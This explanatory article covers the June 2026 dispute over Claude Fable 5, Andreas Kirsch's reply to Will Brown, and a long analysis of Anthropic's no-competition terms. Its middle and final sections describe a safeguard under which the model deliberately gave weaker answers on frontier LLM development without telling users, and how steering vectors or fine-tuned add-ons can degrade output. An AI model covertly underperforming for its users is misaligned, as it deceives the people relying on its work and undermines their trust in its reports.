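# Andreas Kirsch and the June 2026 Dispute over Anthropic's Ban on Building Competing Models with Claude

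## What happened between 9 and 11 June 2026?

In June 2026 AI researchers and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had a public dispute over whether customers may use Claude to build their own AI models. Anthropic's customer contract already prohibited building competing models. On 9 June the company released a new model, Claude Fable 5, and disclosed in its documentation that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some kinds of AI development without telling the user. Researchers protested, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic, played a small part in the dispute. He posted a short reply on the social network X on 10 June, and a news aggregator named him in a headline about contract terms that block open-source model building.

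Accounts of those days tend to confuse a contract clause, a technical safeguard and a reversal. The clause predated Fable 5, and Anthropic kept it. The safeguard was new with Fable 5 and enforced the clause by interfering with the model's answers. In the reversal, Anthropic stopped hiding this restriction but did not remove it. In the business press, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrongly described the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model. Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would still answer the request itself, but less well.

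### Anthropic and its two new models

Claude models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Developers first train such a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then turn it into an assistant with a particular character in later stages. The result is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Customers use the model through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send it requests.

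Opus was the top tier of Claude models until April 2026, when Anthropic revealed a higher tier, the Mythos class. It gave the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic worried that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release.

Anthropic released two more Mythos-class models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are two configurations of a single model, with the same weights. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the general public with more safeguards, at twice the price of Opus 4.8, previously the best model available to ordinary customers. In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic explained that *fable* comes from the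 Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", which is akin to the Greek *mythos*, and that the two models differ only in their safeguards.

Most of those safeguards were visible to users from the start. A classifier, a separate AI system, flags requests on restricted subjects. A flagged request goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback, and the user sees a notice. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three restricted subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can send Claude many prompts and train its own model on the answers, which gives that model some of Claude's abilities without the rival having to develop them.

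Anthropic put the share of sessions with any fallback at under 5%, and conceded that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June triggered a downgrade. A day or so later, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Users could see these downgrades when they happened, but much of the anger that followed was about another restriction that was hidden from them.

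### Tuesday 9 June: the release and a paragraph on page 13

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages. On page 13, in Section 1.5, Anthropic disclosed that it also restricted "frontier LLM development", a subject its launch post had left out. Its examples were building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. For these requests, Fable 5 would answer with reduced effectiveness instead of using a fallback, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

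Anthropic said it introduced the restriction because it feared speeding up AI development, and in particular helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without matching protections. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic had raised this concern about AI development before. The card refers back to a February 2026 risk report, and Futurism noted that only days before the launch Anthropic had published a report on what might follow "when AI builds itself".

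Reporters described the paragraph as buried, which is partly fair. It was on page 13, the second page of the card's introduction, so anyone reading from the start would have reached it quickly. But Anthropic's launch post told customers they would learn of every fallback and didn't mention the restriction, which worked without one. Anyone who read only the post would have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden limits.

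About 35 minutes into a thread titled *System Card* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter praised the new safeguards for moving gracefully to a slightly weaker model instead of refusing outright. Seven minutes later, another posted a summary of the card that mentioned only the visible fallback. Ten minutes after that, a user named bkjlblh pasted in the paragraph from Section 1.5 without comment. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quoted a longer passage from the same section that day in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on his newsletter Interconnects. At least two people, and probably more, had therefore found the paragraph on the day of release, but no record shows who found it first.

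Jonathon Ready wrote the blog post whose title other sites reused. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credited Ready with drawing attention to the paragraph, quoted it at length on 10 June, and wrote that he believed Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind. On Lobsters, a smaller programmers' forum, the user reissbaker opened a thread under the same title. One participant defended Anthropic, arguing that distillation is a real threat to anyone who pays to develop new models. Another pointed out that Anthropic had a separate, visible safeguard against distillation, and that the silent one applied to people who merely asked Fable 5 about subjects such as pretraining. The reply was that this was "much more serious, then". The thread also included a complaint that the launch post, which presumably far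 more people read than the card, did not mention the silent safeguard.

### Wednesday 10 June: protest, Kirsch's reply and an apology

The protest on social media began within hours of the release and grew overnight. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported for Fortune that the critics included open-source researchers, who had long disliked Anthropic's closed approach, and also AI safety experts who normally side with the company. Former Anthropic employees joined in. Robert Scoble, who has blogged about technology for decades, wrote that he had never seen the AI community so angry at a major release, a remark that DeepLearning.AI's newsletter picked up in *Behold Mythos!*

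The open-source researchers had a direct stake because many of them build models for others to use. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. For a model to be strictly open-source, the developer must also publish the code and training data, though many people in this dispute used the two terms interchangeably. Claude is neither, so researchers who want its help with an open model depend on what Anthropic allows.

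The safety experts introduced a different distinction, between capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and alignment research, which aims to make them act as their developers and users intend. It became a central point of contention whether anyone could restrict help with the first without restricting help with the second. Kirsch's name comes up most often on this point, though his own contribution on 10 June was brief. In the recorded thread, Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect made the claim, often credited to Kirsch, that the two kinds of research cannot be separated.

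Anthropic backed down the same day. It told Wired and Fortune that it would make the safeguards for frontier LLM development visible, and Maxwell Zeff broke the news in Wired. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a company spokesperson said, and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer notice from ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers on X. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests on cybersecurity and biology already did.

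The time of the reversal is less certain than the date. Goldman's article is time-stamped 1:43 p.m. Eastern, but she wrote that Anthropic told Fortune of the change "later", after the protest she had described. Fortune may well have published a story about the backlash first and updated it when the statement arrived. Understanding AI reported that the announcement came late on Wednesday evening, which would fit the ClaudeDevs notice better than the afternoon time stamp. Either way, Anthropic abandoned the silent safeguard less than two days after disclosing it.

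### Thursday 11 June: the rewritten system card

On 11 June Anthropic published a revised system card with a changelog at the front. It changed Section 1.5 to describe a classifier that triggers a fallback to an Opus model, and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running under the earlier version of the safeguards. It also removed the word "further" from a later passage, on the grounds that the safeguards for frontier LLM development no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards.

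Anthropic kept a section on concerns about the initial version of the safeguards in the model welfare part of the card, which examines how its models appear to regard their own circumstances. The section's heading calls them "our competitive use safeguards", a blunter name than the one in Section 1.5.

The cover of the revised card is still dated 9 June, so a reader who skips the changelog could mistake the new Section 1.5 for what Anthropic published at launch. The original wording survives in quotations by bkjlblh, Willison and Lambert. These match word for word where they overlap, and two of the three date from the day of release, so there is little doubt about what the original paragraph contained.

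On 11 June, Lambert added a note to his post crediting Anthropic for the quick change. The same day, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that the company would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because its terms of service still prohibited using Claude to create competing AI systems.

On 13 June, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) relayed Anthropic's announcement that the US government, citing national security, had issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for all customers. This larger interruption was separate from the dispute over competing models, since the government ordered it and it applied regardless of what people were building. On 30 June, in a notice that Willison (2026) reposted,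 Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day.

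## What did Andreas Kirsch say, and whose argument was it?

On 10 June, Kirsch replied to Will Brown, whose employer, Prime Intellect, trains open-weight models. Brown had complained that Anthropic now explicitly barred him from using its newest public model for his work. He had also argued that capability research and alignment research are coupled. Kirsch answered that, as he read the system card, the terms of service had already barred Brown, and Brown had used Claude anyway. Kirsch did not address the argument about coupling.

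### Kirsch's work before the dispute

Kirsch has been a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London since September 2024, according to the CV on his GitHub profile, BlackHC. He had previously spent three years as a software engineer at Google in Zürich, then worked at DeepMind in 2016 and 2017, working to make the company's machine-learning software run faster. In the first half of 2018 he held a fellowship at Newspeak House in London, where he worked on a series of events about AI and politics. He then did a doctorate at Oxford under the machine-learning researcher Yarin Gal and spent a year at the image-generation company Midjourney, where his work included data pipelines and synthetic data. His page on the website of Gal's research group, OATML, lists his interests as Bayesian deep learning, which tries to measure how uncertain a neural network's predictions are, and "ethics and safety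 in AI".

His best-known doctoral work is on active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people should label for it, since labelling is slow and expensive. A common method scores each candidate separately, by how much information its label would give about the model's parameters, and sends the highest scorers for labelling. These are often near-duplicates, so once someone has labelled one of them, the rest add little. In 2019 Kirsch, Joost van Amersfoort and Gal published BatchBALD, which scores the whole batch together by the mutual information between its labels and the model's parameters, so information that several examples share counts only once. Finding the best possible batch would take too long, so BatchBALD adds one example at a time, which guarantees a score of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible.

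Kirsch later helped apply similar ideas to ordinary training, where the labels already exist but computing time is limited. Many earlier methods concentrated on the hardest examples, but some of those are hard only because they are noisy or mislabelled, and training on them does not help. Kirsch worked with Sören Mindermann, Jan Brauner and others to develop a method that selects examples the model has not yet learnt, can learn, and would benefit from learning. It reached good results in far fewer training steps.

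Since 2024 he has also published on language models. ML Anthology's *Kirsch, Andreas* lists a paper on filtering pretraining text and one on min-p sampling, a rule for choosing each next word to keep the output coherent but not dull. He wrote another alone, on how estimates of a model's uncertainty can collapse as models get larger.

Given this record, Kirsch could easily have made Brown's argument himself. Choosing better training data makes models cheaper to train, which ordinarily counts as capability research, and pretraining pipelines were Anthropic's first example of frontier LLM development. Knowing when a model's predictions are uncertain matters for reliability, and so for safety. Kirsch has used much the same mathematics for both problems. That may be one reason the argument seemed believable under his name, but it isn't evidence that he made it.

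### The exchange with Brown

Brown complained in his post that Fable 5 was the first public model he was explicitly not allowed to use for his work. His claim about coupling concerned research in general, and it bears on whether a developer can withhold help with capability research alone.

Kirsch replied only to the complaint. His reply seems to rest on Anthropic's remark in the original Section 1.5 that developing competing models "already violates our Terms of Service" (quoted in Willison 2026 and Interconnects). If so, the prohibition applied to Opus 4.8 and earlier Claude models, so Fable 5 could not have been the first model that Brown was barred from using. If he had used those models to build his own, he would have been breaking the terms for some time.

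Kirsch's reply doesn't establish that Brown had broken any rule. He relied on the system card, where Anthropic sums up its contract in half a sentence, rather than on the contract itself. In that paragraph Anthropic also uses "frontier LLM development" and "competing models" as though they meant the same thing, but a researcher can ask for help with distributed training without intending to compete with Anthropic. Whether Brown's work counted as competition depends on how the terms define it.

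Brown can also fairly defend the word "explicitly". The older clause covered competing products in general, while the new document names pretraining pipelines and training infrastructure and describes a mechanism for giving worse help with them. Someone in Brown's job could have used Claude for years without thinking the clause was aimed at him, but could hardly have thought the same of Section 1.5. So both men may have been right. The prohibition was old, as Kirsch pointed out, but Anthropic had never before spelled it out for Brown's line of work or built it into a model.

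Few people saw Kirsch's reply, which may have been a correction. It had 198 recorded views, compared with 52,100 views and about 1,500 likes for Brown's post. Replies on X normally reach far fewer people than the posts they answer, so the gap is weak evidence about the merits of what Kirsch wrote. But with so few views, his reply is very unlikely to have played any part in changing Anthropic's mind.

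### A correction or a joke?

On a plain reading, Kirsch was correcting Brown, who had said that something was new, by pointing to a document that contradicted this. This would be in character. Kirsch's publications include an attempt to reproduce another group's findings on pruning training data, which reported that one of them did not hold up, and a critical note on a paper about predicting how well models generalise. He also received a NeurIPS award for reviewing in 2021. On this reading, the remark that Brown had used Claude anyway was meant to tease Brown.

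But Kirsch may have been making fun of the terms. Anthropic justified the new safeguard by saying that it would avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms", which suggests secretive rivals and fraudulent accounts. Brown was a researcher at a known company, complaining under his own name. If he was already in breach, then presumably so were many other people who build models and use Claude to write code, and a rule that so many people break without noticing is hard to take seriously. Kirsch could have made that point just by repeating, deadpan, what the system card implied.

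The reply included an emoji, which suggests that he was not entirely serious but doesn't show whom he was laughing at. His other public remarks from that spring help only a little. Google, his employer, had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks, hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked it to refuse. Kirsch told Business Insider that he was "incredibly ashamed", a remark that IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* repeated. On X, as quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, he dismissed part of the contract as "meaningless weasel words". He evidently pays attention to contract language and is willing to ridicule it, which fits the idea of a joke about Anthropic's terms. But he attacked his own employer's contract bluntly, so he might have been just as plain if he had wanted to attack Anthropic's terms.

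Kirsch's reply was more likely a correction than a joke about the terms. It reads as a correction whatever the tone, while the joke depends on an emoji and on guessing what he found funny. He could also have meant both. Either way, he was not making an argument about capability and alignment research.

### How Digg's headline changed the story

Digg was the news aggregator that named Kirsch in its headline, and it added beneath that the policy "treats capability and alignment research as inseparable". Someone who saw only Digg's version would conclude that a Google DeepMind scientist had attacked Anthropic's terms on behalf of open-source developers, on the grounds that the two kinds of research cannot be separated.

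Almost all of that argument is Brown's. If Kirsch was making a correction, he weakened the complaint by denying that the prohibition was new, and Digg had in effect credited him with the position he was answering.

Digg's line about inseparable research also changes Brown's argument. Brown argued that capability and alignment research are bound up with each other, whatever Anthropic's policy may be. Digg presented this as a description of the policy, as if Anthropic had declared the two inseparable and restricted both for that reason. Anthropic wrote nothing of the kind in the paragraph at issue. If anything, its safeguard relied on the opposite assumption, that a developer can pick out requests for frontier LLM development and leave other research more or less alone. Brown was objecting to that assumption, so Digg's wording attributed to Anthropic something close to its critic's view.

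The cause of the mistake is unknown, but the simplest explanation is that whoever or whatever summarised the thread for Digg merged a reply with the post above it and kept the name of the person with the better-known employer. Brown was a customer objecting to a restriction on his own work. Readers might reasonably discount the same complaint from a scientist at Google DeepMind, because it would look more like one large laboratory criticising another. There is no sign that Kirsch was speaking for Google.

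Digg also lists a second post by Kirsch, but the recorded thread does not include its text. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, which dates this one to 11:27 UTC on 10 June, about six hours before the time stamp on Fortune's report of Anthropic's retreat. Kirsch may have said something about capability and alignment research in that post, which would make Digg's summary less mistaken than it looks. Of the two, only Brown is on record as making the argument.

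Later that month, Kirsch criticised the conduct of his own employer, Google DeepMind. At the end of June, the newsletter writer thezvi summarised his view in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Kirsch thought that DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had relied on a strong safety culture and trusted leadership instead of formal governance, and that this approach failed when the Pentagon contract tested it. He is campaigning for union recognition at DeepMind alongside UTAW, a British union branch for technology workers. His criticism shows that he generally prefers binding rules to good intentions, but not what he thinks of Anthropic's rule against building competing models or whether he agrees with Brown about the research.

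## What do Anthropic's terms forbid?

Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to develop products or services, such as AI models, that compete with its own. It has done so since at least September 2023. How much research the ban covers is less clear, because Anthropic's consumer and business contracts are worded differently and neither defines competition.

### The two contracts

Which contract applies depends mostly on how someone gets access to Claude. Anthropic's consumer terms cover its Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of its programming tool, Claude Code, and its agent for office work, Claude Cowork, through those plans. Its commercial terms cover use through an API key. A researcher with a Pro subscription at home and an API key at work has accepted both.

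Section 3 of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 8 October 2025, lists nine forbidden uses. One is to "develop any products or services that compete with our Services". Under the terms, this includes using Claude "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", or reselling the services. Users may not help anyone else do these things either.

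Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit businesses from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", including "to train competing AI models", and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. This clause differs from the consumer clause in two ways that matter to researchers. It refers to "competing AI models" rather than "any" model, and it makes an exception for uses that Anthropic has expressly approved.

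Neither clause uses the system card's phrase "frontier LLM development" or sets a threshold for size or computing power. A small chatbot can compete with Claude, while a huge weather model trained on thousands of chips probably doesn't.

### Was anything new in June 2026?

An early version of the clause appears in Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), effective 6 September 2023, when a single contract covered the app and the API. It barred developing products that "supplant or compete with" Anthropic's services, which already included developing or training any AI model. In January 2024 Anthropic gave businesses a separate contract, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), with the narrower phrase "competing AI models" and the exception for approved uses. A month later, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) dropped "supplant" but kept the rest of the clause.

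The ban on reselling was the only later addition to either clause. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), effective 1 May 2024, does not include it, but the British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 1 May 2025, does. The ban does not affect research.

The clauses predate Fable 5. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the commercial clause on 11 May 2026, four weeks before the release. The wording in that record, *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, matches the current text. The consumer terms were eight months old at the time of the dispute and still carried the same date when ConductAtlas checked them in October 2026.

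### Any model, or only competing ones?

The scope of the consumer clause depends largely on the word "any". On a broad reading, Anthropic treats the development of every machine-learning model as competition, so someone who asks Claude for help with a spam filter would be in breach. This reading has some support. Anthropic wrote "competing AI models" for businesses and could have written the same for consumers. The mention of AI models also adds little to the words before it if only competing models count. In a support article, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic says it prohibits customers from using its services "to train or develop AI models without our written permission", with no mention of competition.

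On a narrow reading, "including" introduces an example of the category named just before it, products and services that compete with Anthropic's, so the clause doesn't cover a model that competes with nothing. The support article favours this reading on balance, because it permits customers to train models that "don't compete with Anthropic's own models", which the contract would forbid on the broad reading. The article's examples are tools for sentiment analysis, content categorisation, summarisation, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection, all of which developers commonly build with machine learning.

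The narrow reading is the better one, but users can't rely on it completely. A support article is good evidence of how Anthropic understands its own clause, but it is not obviously part of the contract, and Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. (The article had the same wording on 14 June 2026, so Anthropic did not revise it in the days around the dispute.) Consumers in the United States have further protection because California law governs their contract. When other ways of interpreting an unclear term fail, that law resolves the doubt against the party that caused it, usually the drafter. Businesses give up this protection, since the commercial terms treat neither side as the drafter, but they need it less because their clause mentions only competing models.

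The article has its own contradiction. It prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce. If a shop has Claude label customer reviews as positive or negative and then trains a small classifier on the labels, it is using Claude's outputs as training targets, yet sentiment analysis is on the permitted list. Presumably Anthropic means targets for competing models, but the article doesn't say so.

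### Outputs, code and other people's models

The support article mainly covers distillation, which both contracts clearly forbid if the resulting model competes with Claude. The ban applies even though customers own their outputs, because they have separately promised not to use the service for this purpose.

The terms forbid using Claude to write training code for a competing model nearly as clearly as they forbid distillation. Here the customer asks Claude to write or debug the software that trains the model, but the training data comes from elsewhere and includes none of Claude's text. Both clauses mainly prohibit using Claude to "build" or "develop" a competing product, and they mention training only as an example. Someone who has Claude write the training software for a rival chatbot is using Claude to build that chatbot in any ordinary sense. This holds even if "to train competing AI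 models" refers only to training on outputs, as one could argue. The ban on code matters for the June dispute because help with a pretraining pipeline is largely help with code.

Using Claude to study a model someone else has trained is much less likely to breach the terms. A researcher who asks Claude to analyse test results, or to write software that inspects the model's internal workings, isn't developing a model. Both contracts also ban reverse engineering, but only of Anthropic's own services. The support article also prohibits "Reverse engineering training methods" without specifying whose, though the context suggests Anthropic's.

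It is less clear whether the terms forbid benchmarking, in which a developer compares its own model with Claude. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies building AI systems may find it difficult to stay within the terms if they use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for benchmarking. Running the comparison doesn't train a model, but a company that uses the scores to decide what to improve next is arguably using Claude to develop a competing product.

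### Four cases

Anthropic's support article permits a student to fine-tune Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, on Claude's outputs to make a tool that sorts court judgments by subject. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The article explicitly prohibits training Llama on Claude's conversations to make and publish a general chatbot.

Whether the terms forbid a chatbot that the student never releases could be argued either way. Coursework on a laptop is hardly a product or service, and it takes no customers from Anthropic. But the consumer clause also mentions developing or training "any" model, and the article lists general-purpose chatbots as prohibited without an exception for private ones. On the narrow reading, the student is probably safe, particularly if Claude only helped with the code. A cautious student could use an API key instead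 of a Pro subscription to come under the commercial clause, which mentions only competing models and lets Anthropic approve exceptions.

A non-profit that pretrains an open model for general use has the weakest position of the four. Its charitable status doesn't help, because the clauses concern competition, not profit, and a free model may compete quite effectively with a paid one. The support article also prohibits "Models designed for open-ended text generation", which describes almost any general language model. The terms clearly bar the non-profit from having Claude generate the training text, and almost as clearly from having it write the pretraining code. The non-profit would have a better argument if its model were no real substitute for Claude, such as a small model trained to study how models learn, or one trained on protein sequences. Otherwise it needs Anthropic's approval.

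Will Brown's employer, Prime Intellect, is a company, but its position on this point is much the same. If Brown was using Claude to build general-purpose open-weight models without Anthropic's approval, Kirsch was probably right that the terms already barred him from doing so. There is no record of how Brown used Claude or whether Prime Intellect had an agreement with Anthropic.

Safety researchers who probe an open-weight model are mostly within the terms. They might, for example, record the numbers inside the model while it answers questions, and train a small classifier on them to detect when the model is giving an answer it has reason to treat as false. The classifier is a machine-learning model, so the broad reading of the consumer clause would forbid it. But it doesn't compete with anything Anthropic sells, and specialised classifiers and anomaly detection are both on the permitted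 list. If the researchers used what they learned to train and release a safer general-purpose assistant, it would compete with Claude, and neither clause has an exception for good motives.

A software firm that trains no models may still be in breach if its product overlaps with Claude's, because both clauses cover products and services of every kind, with AI models as one example. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the newsletter writer mkotlikov argues that this should worry ordinary software companies more than AI laboratories. Harvey and Legora sell legal software built on Claude, and according to mkotlikov they now compete with the legal features of Claude Cowork. Cowork connects to more of other companies' tools every month, so the range of possible competitors keeps growing.

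Anthropic can widen the prohibition without changing its contract, just by launching a new product, which is a weakness in the drafting. But the firm has good arguments. In the commercial terms, Anthropic expressly allows businesses to use Claude "to power products and services" for their own customers, and that permission would be worth little if any overlap counted as competition. A firm that built its product before Anthropic entered the market could also say it wasn't building a competing product at the time, although this is less persuasive for later versions. The article's examples suggest that Anthropic tolerates such overlap in practice, since Harvey and Legora were still building on Claude and mkotlikov describes no case in which Anthropic used the clause against such a firm. Still, Anthropic states in both contracts that failing to enforce a term does not waive its right to enforce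 it later, so the firm would be safer with written approval.

### Is the restriction standard in the industry?

In its support article, Anthropic describes its restrictions on training models with Claude's outputs as "standard practice across the AI industry". This is broadly true of the large American companies that sell access to closed models. OpenAI bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Google bars developers from using its Gemini service to build competing models. xAI, which makes Grok, forbids consumers to develop competing models or services. It forbids businesses to use its services to develop anything "similar to or competitive with" them, which is broader than Anthropic's clause because a product could be similar without competing.

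The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the exception among the five companies that Davidson and colleagues studied. When it released its R1 model in January 2025, it announced that customers could use the outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. It also published the model's weights under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them. Many other open-weight models have similarly permissive licences. So the restriction is standard among Anthropic's closest American competitors, but not across the industry.

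Anthropic's statement is also narrower than its terms. It is about training models on outputs, whereas the terms bar competing products and services of any sort. OpenAI's and Google's clauses are about models, so a legal-software firm worried about Claude Cowork would have less to fear from them. Only xAI's terms go as far as Anthropic's on this wider prohibition.

The study by Davidson and colleagues doesn't show whether the restriction is standard, because it didn't look at competition. They collected the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in November 2025 and sorted them into fifteen general categories, such as weapons, child safety, misinformation and platform abuse. They found that Anthropic's terms were the most extensive of the five and the only ones with something in every category. That is consistent with Anthropic writing more restrictions than its rivals in general,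 but it isn't evidence about this particular restriction.

Their account of how such terms affect researchers is more useful. They write that terms are often both detailed and vague, so researchers have to guess what a company meant and hope the company agrees with their guess. They found Anthropic's terms fairly easy to locate, but Google's were scattered over several documents, which makes it hard to know which rules apply. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on academic licences for software and datasets, that would expressly permit genuine research under ethical oversight. This could help the safety group and perhaps the student. Its drafters would first have to decide whether training and releasing a model counts as research, and the non-profit and Anthropic would disagree about that.

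ConductAtlas reports that 267 of the 352 platforms it tracks, about three-quarters, have this type of clause. Its examples from other platforms include Mailchimp's rules on products in demand because of COVID-19 and Stripe's limits on government and utility businesses. The category evidently includes use restrictions of all kinds, so the count shows very little about bans on competition like Anthropic's.

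### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty for an individual is losing their account. Under the consumer terms, Anthropic may suspend or end a user's access without notice if it believes the user has broken the rules, and a subscriber who loses access for a violation gets no refund. Anthropic may also delete the user's conversations and other data.

Under the consumer contract, users agree that a breach of Section 3, which contains the no-competition clause, would cause Anthropic irreparable harm. They also agree not to oppose an injunction (a court order to stop) or demand proof of actual damage, though a court could still refuse the injunction. Users promise to cover Anthropic's losses and reasonable legal fees arising from an actual or alleged breach. The contract limits Anthropic's liability to $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever is more, but sets no such limit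 for the user.

A breach might also make it unclear who owns the outputs. Anthropic transfers its rights in them "Subject to your compliance with our Terms", and the commercial contract has a similar condition. Someone who trained a competing model on Claude's answers may therefore never have received those rights. It is uncertain how much this matters, because Anthropic transfers its rights only "if any" exist, and it may have none in machine-written text.

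Anthropic treats businesses more gently. It may suspend a business that it reasonably believes is breaking the no-competition clause, but must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the business has fixed the problem. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice before ending the contract for a serious breach, and the business can fix the breach during that time. It can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. Neither side can recover lost profits from the other, or damages above the fees the business paid over the previous twelve months. The business must also defend Anthropic against third-party lawsuits over the forbidden use, and the limit based on fees doesn't apply to those lawsuits.

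On paper, a student with a Pro subscription has accepted a vaguer prohibition and heavier consequences than a company that spends millions on the API. The difference may never matter in practice, because Anthropic has little reason to sue a student. But a company is more likely to have lawyers who read the contract and to know whom to ask for approval.

### Claude for Open Source

A few months before the dispute, Anthropic began giving some open-source programmers free access to Claude. On 27 February, Willison (2026) described the offer in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* as six months of the $200-a-month Claude Max plan, worth $1,200 at the list price, for up to 10,000 people. Applicants had to be leading maintainers of a public project with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, or a million monthly downloads from npm, a library of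 JavaScript packages. They also had to have worked on the project within the previous three months. Anthropic also invited applications from people who maintained something the ecosystem "quietly depends on". Applications were due to close on 30 June, according to Dataconomy.

Anthropic later widened the criteria. Its *Thank you for everything you ship*, which calls the free plan Claude Ultra, let maintainers qualify with 200,000 monthly downloads or with 500 other projects that depended on theirs. Listed contributors to large projects such as the Linux kernel and the Python language could also apply. Willison (2026) reported in *Codex for Open Source* that OpenAI had followed Anthropic's example within about a week, offering maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, which had the same list price.

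The no-competition clause applies unchanged to the programme's free plan, because Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* supplement its ordinary terms. The maintainer of a popular library for training language models could therefore receive Claude for free in recognition of that work, but still not be allowed to use it to train an open model that competes with Claude.

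## How did Fable 5 enforce the ban, and which research did it reach?

With Fable 5, Anthropic began enforcing part of the no-competition clause inside the model by silently weakening its answers about frontier LLM development. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The amount of other research the safeguard reached is unknown, because users couldn't tell when their answers had been weakened.

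The clause applied to customers building competing products, but the safeguard depended on the subject of a request. It might therefore have affected a university group training a small model that competed with nothing, but it would not have affected a firm selling legal software in competition with Claude Cowork. Anthropic also didn't mention an exemption for businesses it had approved to build a competing product.

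### A weaker answer under the same name

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, preserves the original Section 1.5 in full. Unlike the visible safeguards, the silent one left flagged requests with Fable 5. Anthropic referred only to "our detection methods" for identifying these requests and didn't publish a definition of which requests counted.

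Apart from making Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier models, Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" and wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully". Critics who called the safeguard sabotage therefore went somewhat beyond what Anthropic had described. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that a model might insert a subtle bug into a user's code, but Anthropic's wording suggests a less able assistant, not one that plants errors. The difference may be small for a researcher, since a less able assistant also makes more mistakes and the researcher has no reason to expect them.

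Customers also paid Fable 5's full price for a weakened answer, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and mkotlikov complained about this. Customers whose requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8 at least knew that a cheaper model had answered.

### Prompts, steering vectors and small add-ons

Anthropic said it would use methods "such as" prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It didn't specify which of them were running at launch, so the explanation below covers how these techniques work in general.

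Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads and leaves its weights unchanged. A chatbot normally receives a user's request along with instructions the user never sees, such as which tone to take. When the provider's software detects a restricted subject, it can add another instruction, for example to give only general advice and leave out performance tricks, or it can rewrite the request itself. This takes little time or effort to set up, but it relies on the model following the added instruction, and the model may reveal that it received one.

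A steering vector changes a language model's internal calculations. As the model processes text, each layer turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these lists while the model reads two contrasting sets of examples, such as expert and clumsy programming, and subtract one set's average from the other's. The result is a direction, *v*, that roughly corresponds to the difference between the two sets. The provider can then replace the list *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the steering. Moderate steering towards clumsiness makes the model's code worse but leaves its prose normal, while steering too strongly can make the model incoherent.

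Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a common version, the provider multiplies two thin grids of numbers to make a correction, then adds it to a large grid of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of width 8 hold 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many. An addition this small is easy to store and to switch on only for some requests. If the provider trains it on mediocre answers about distributed training, the model will tend to give similar answers on that topic whenever the addition is on.

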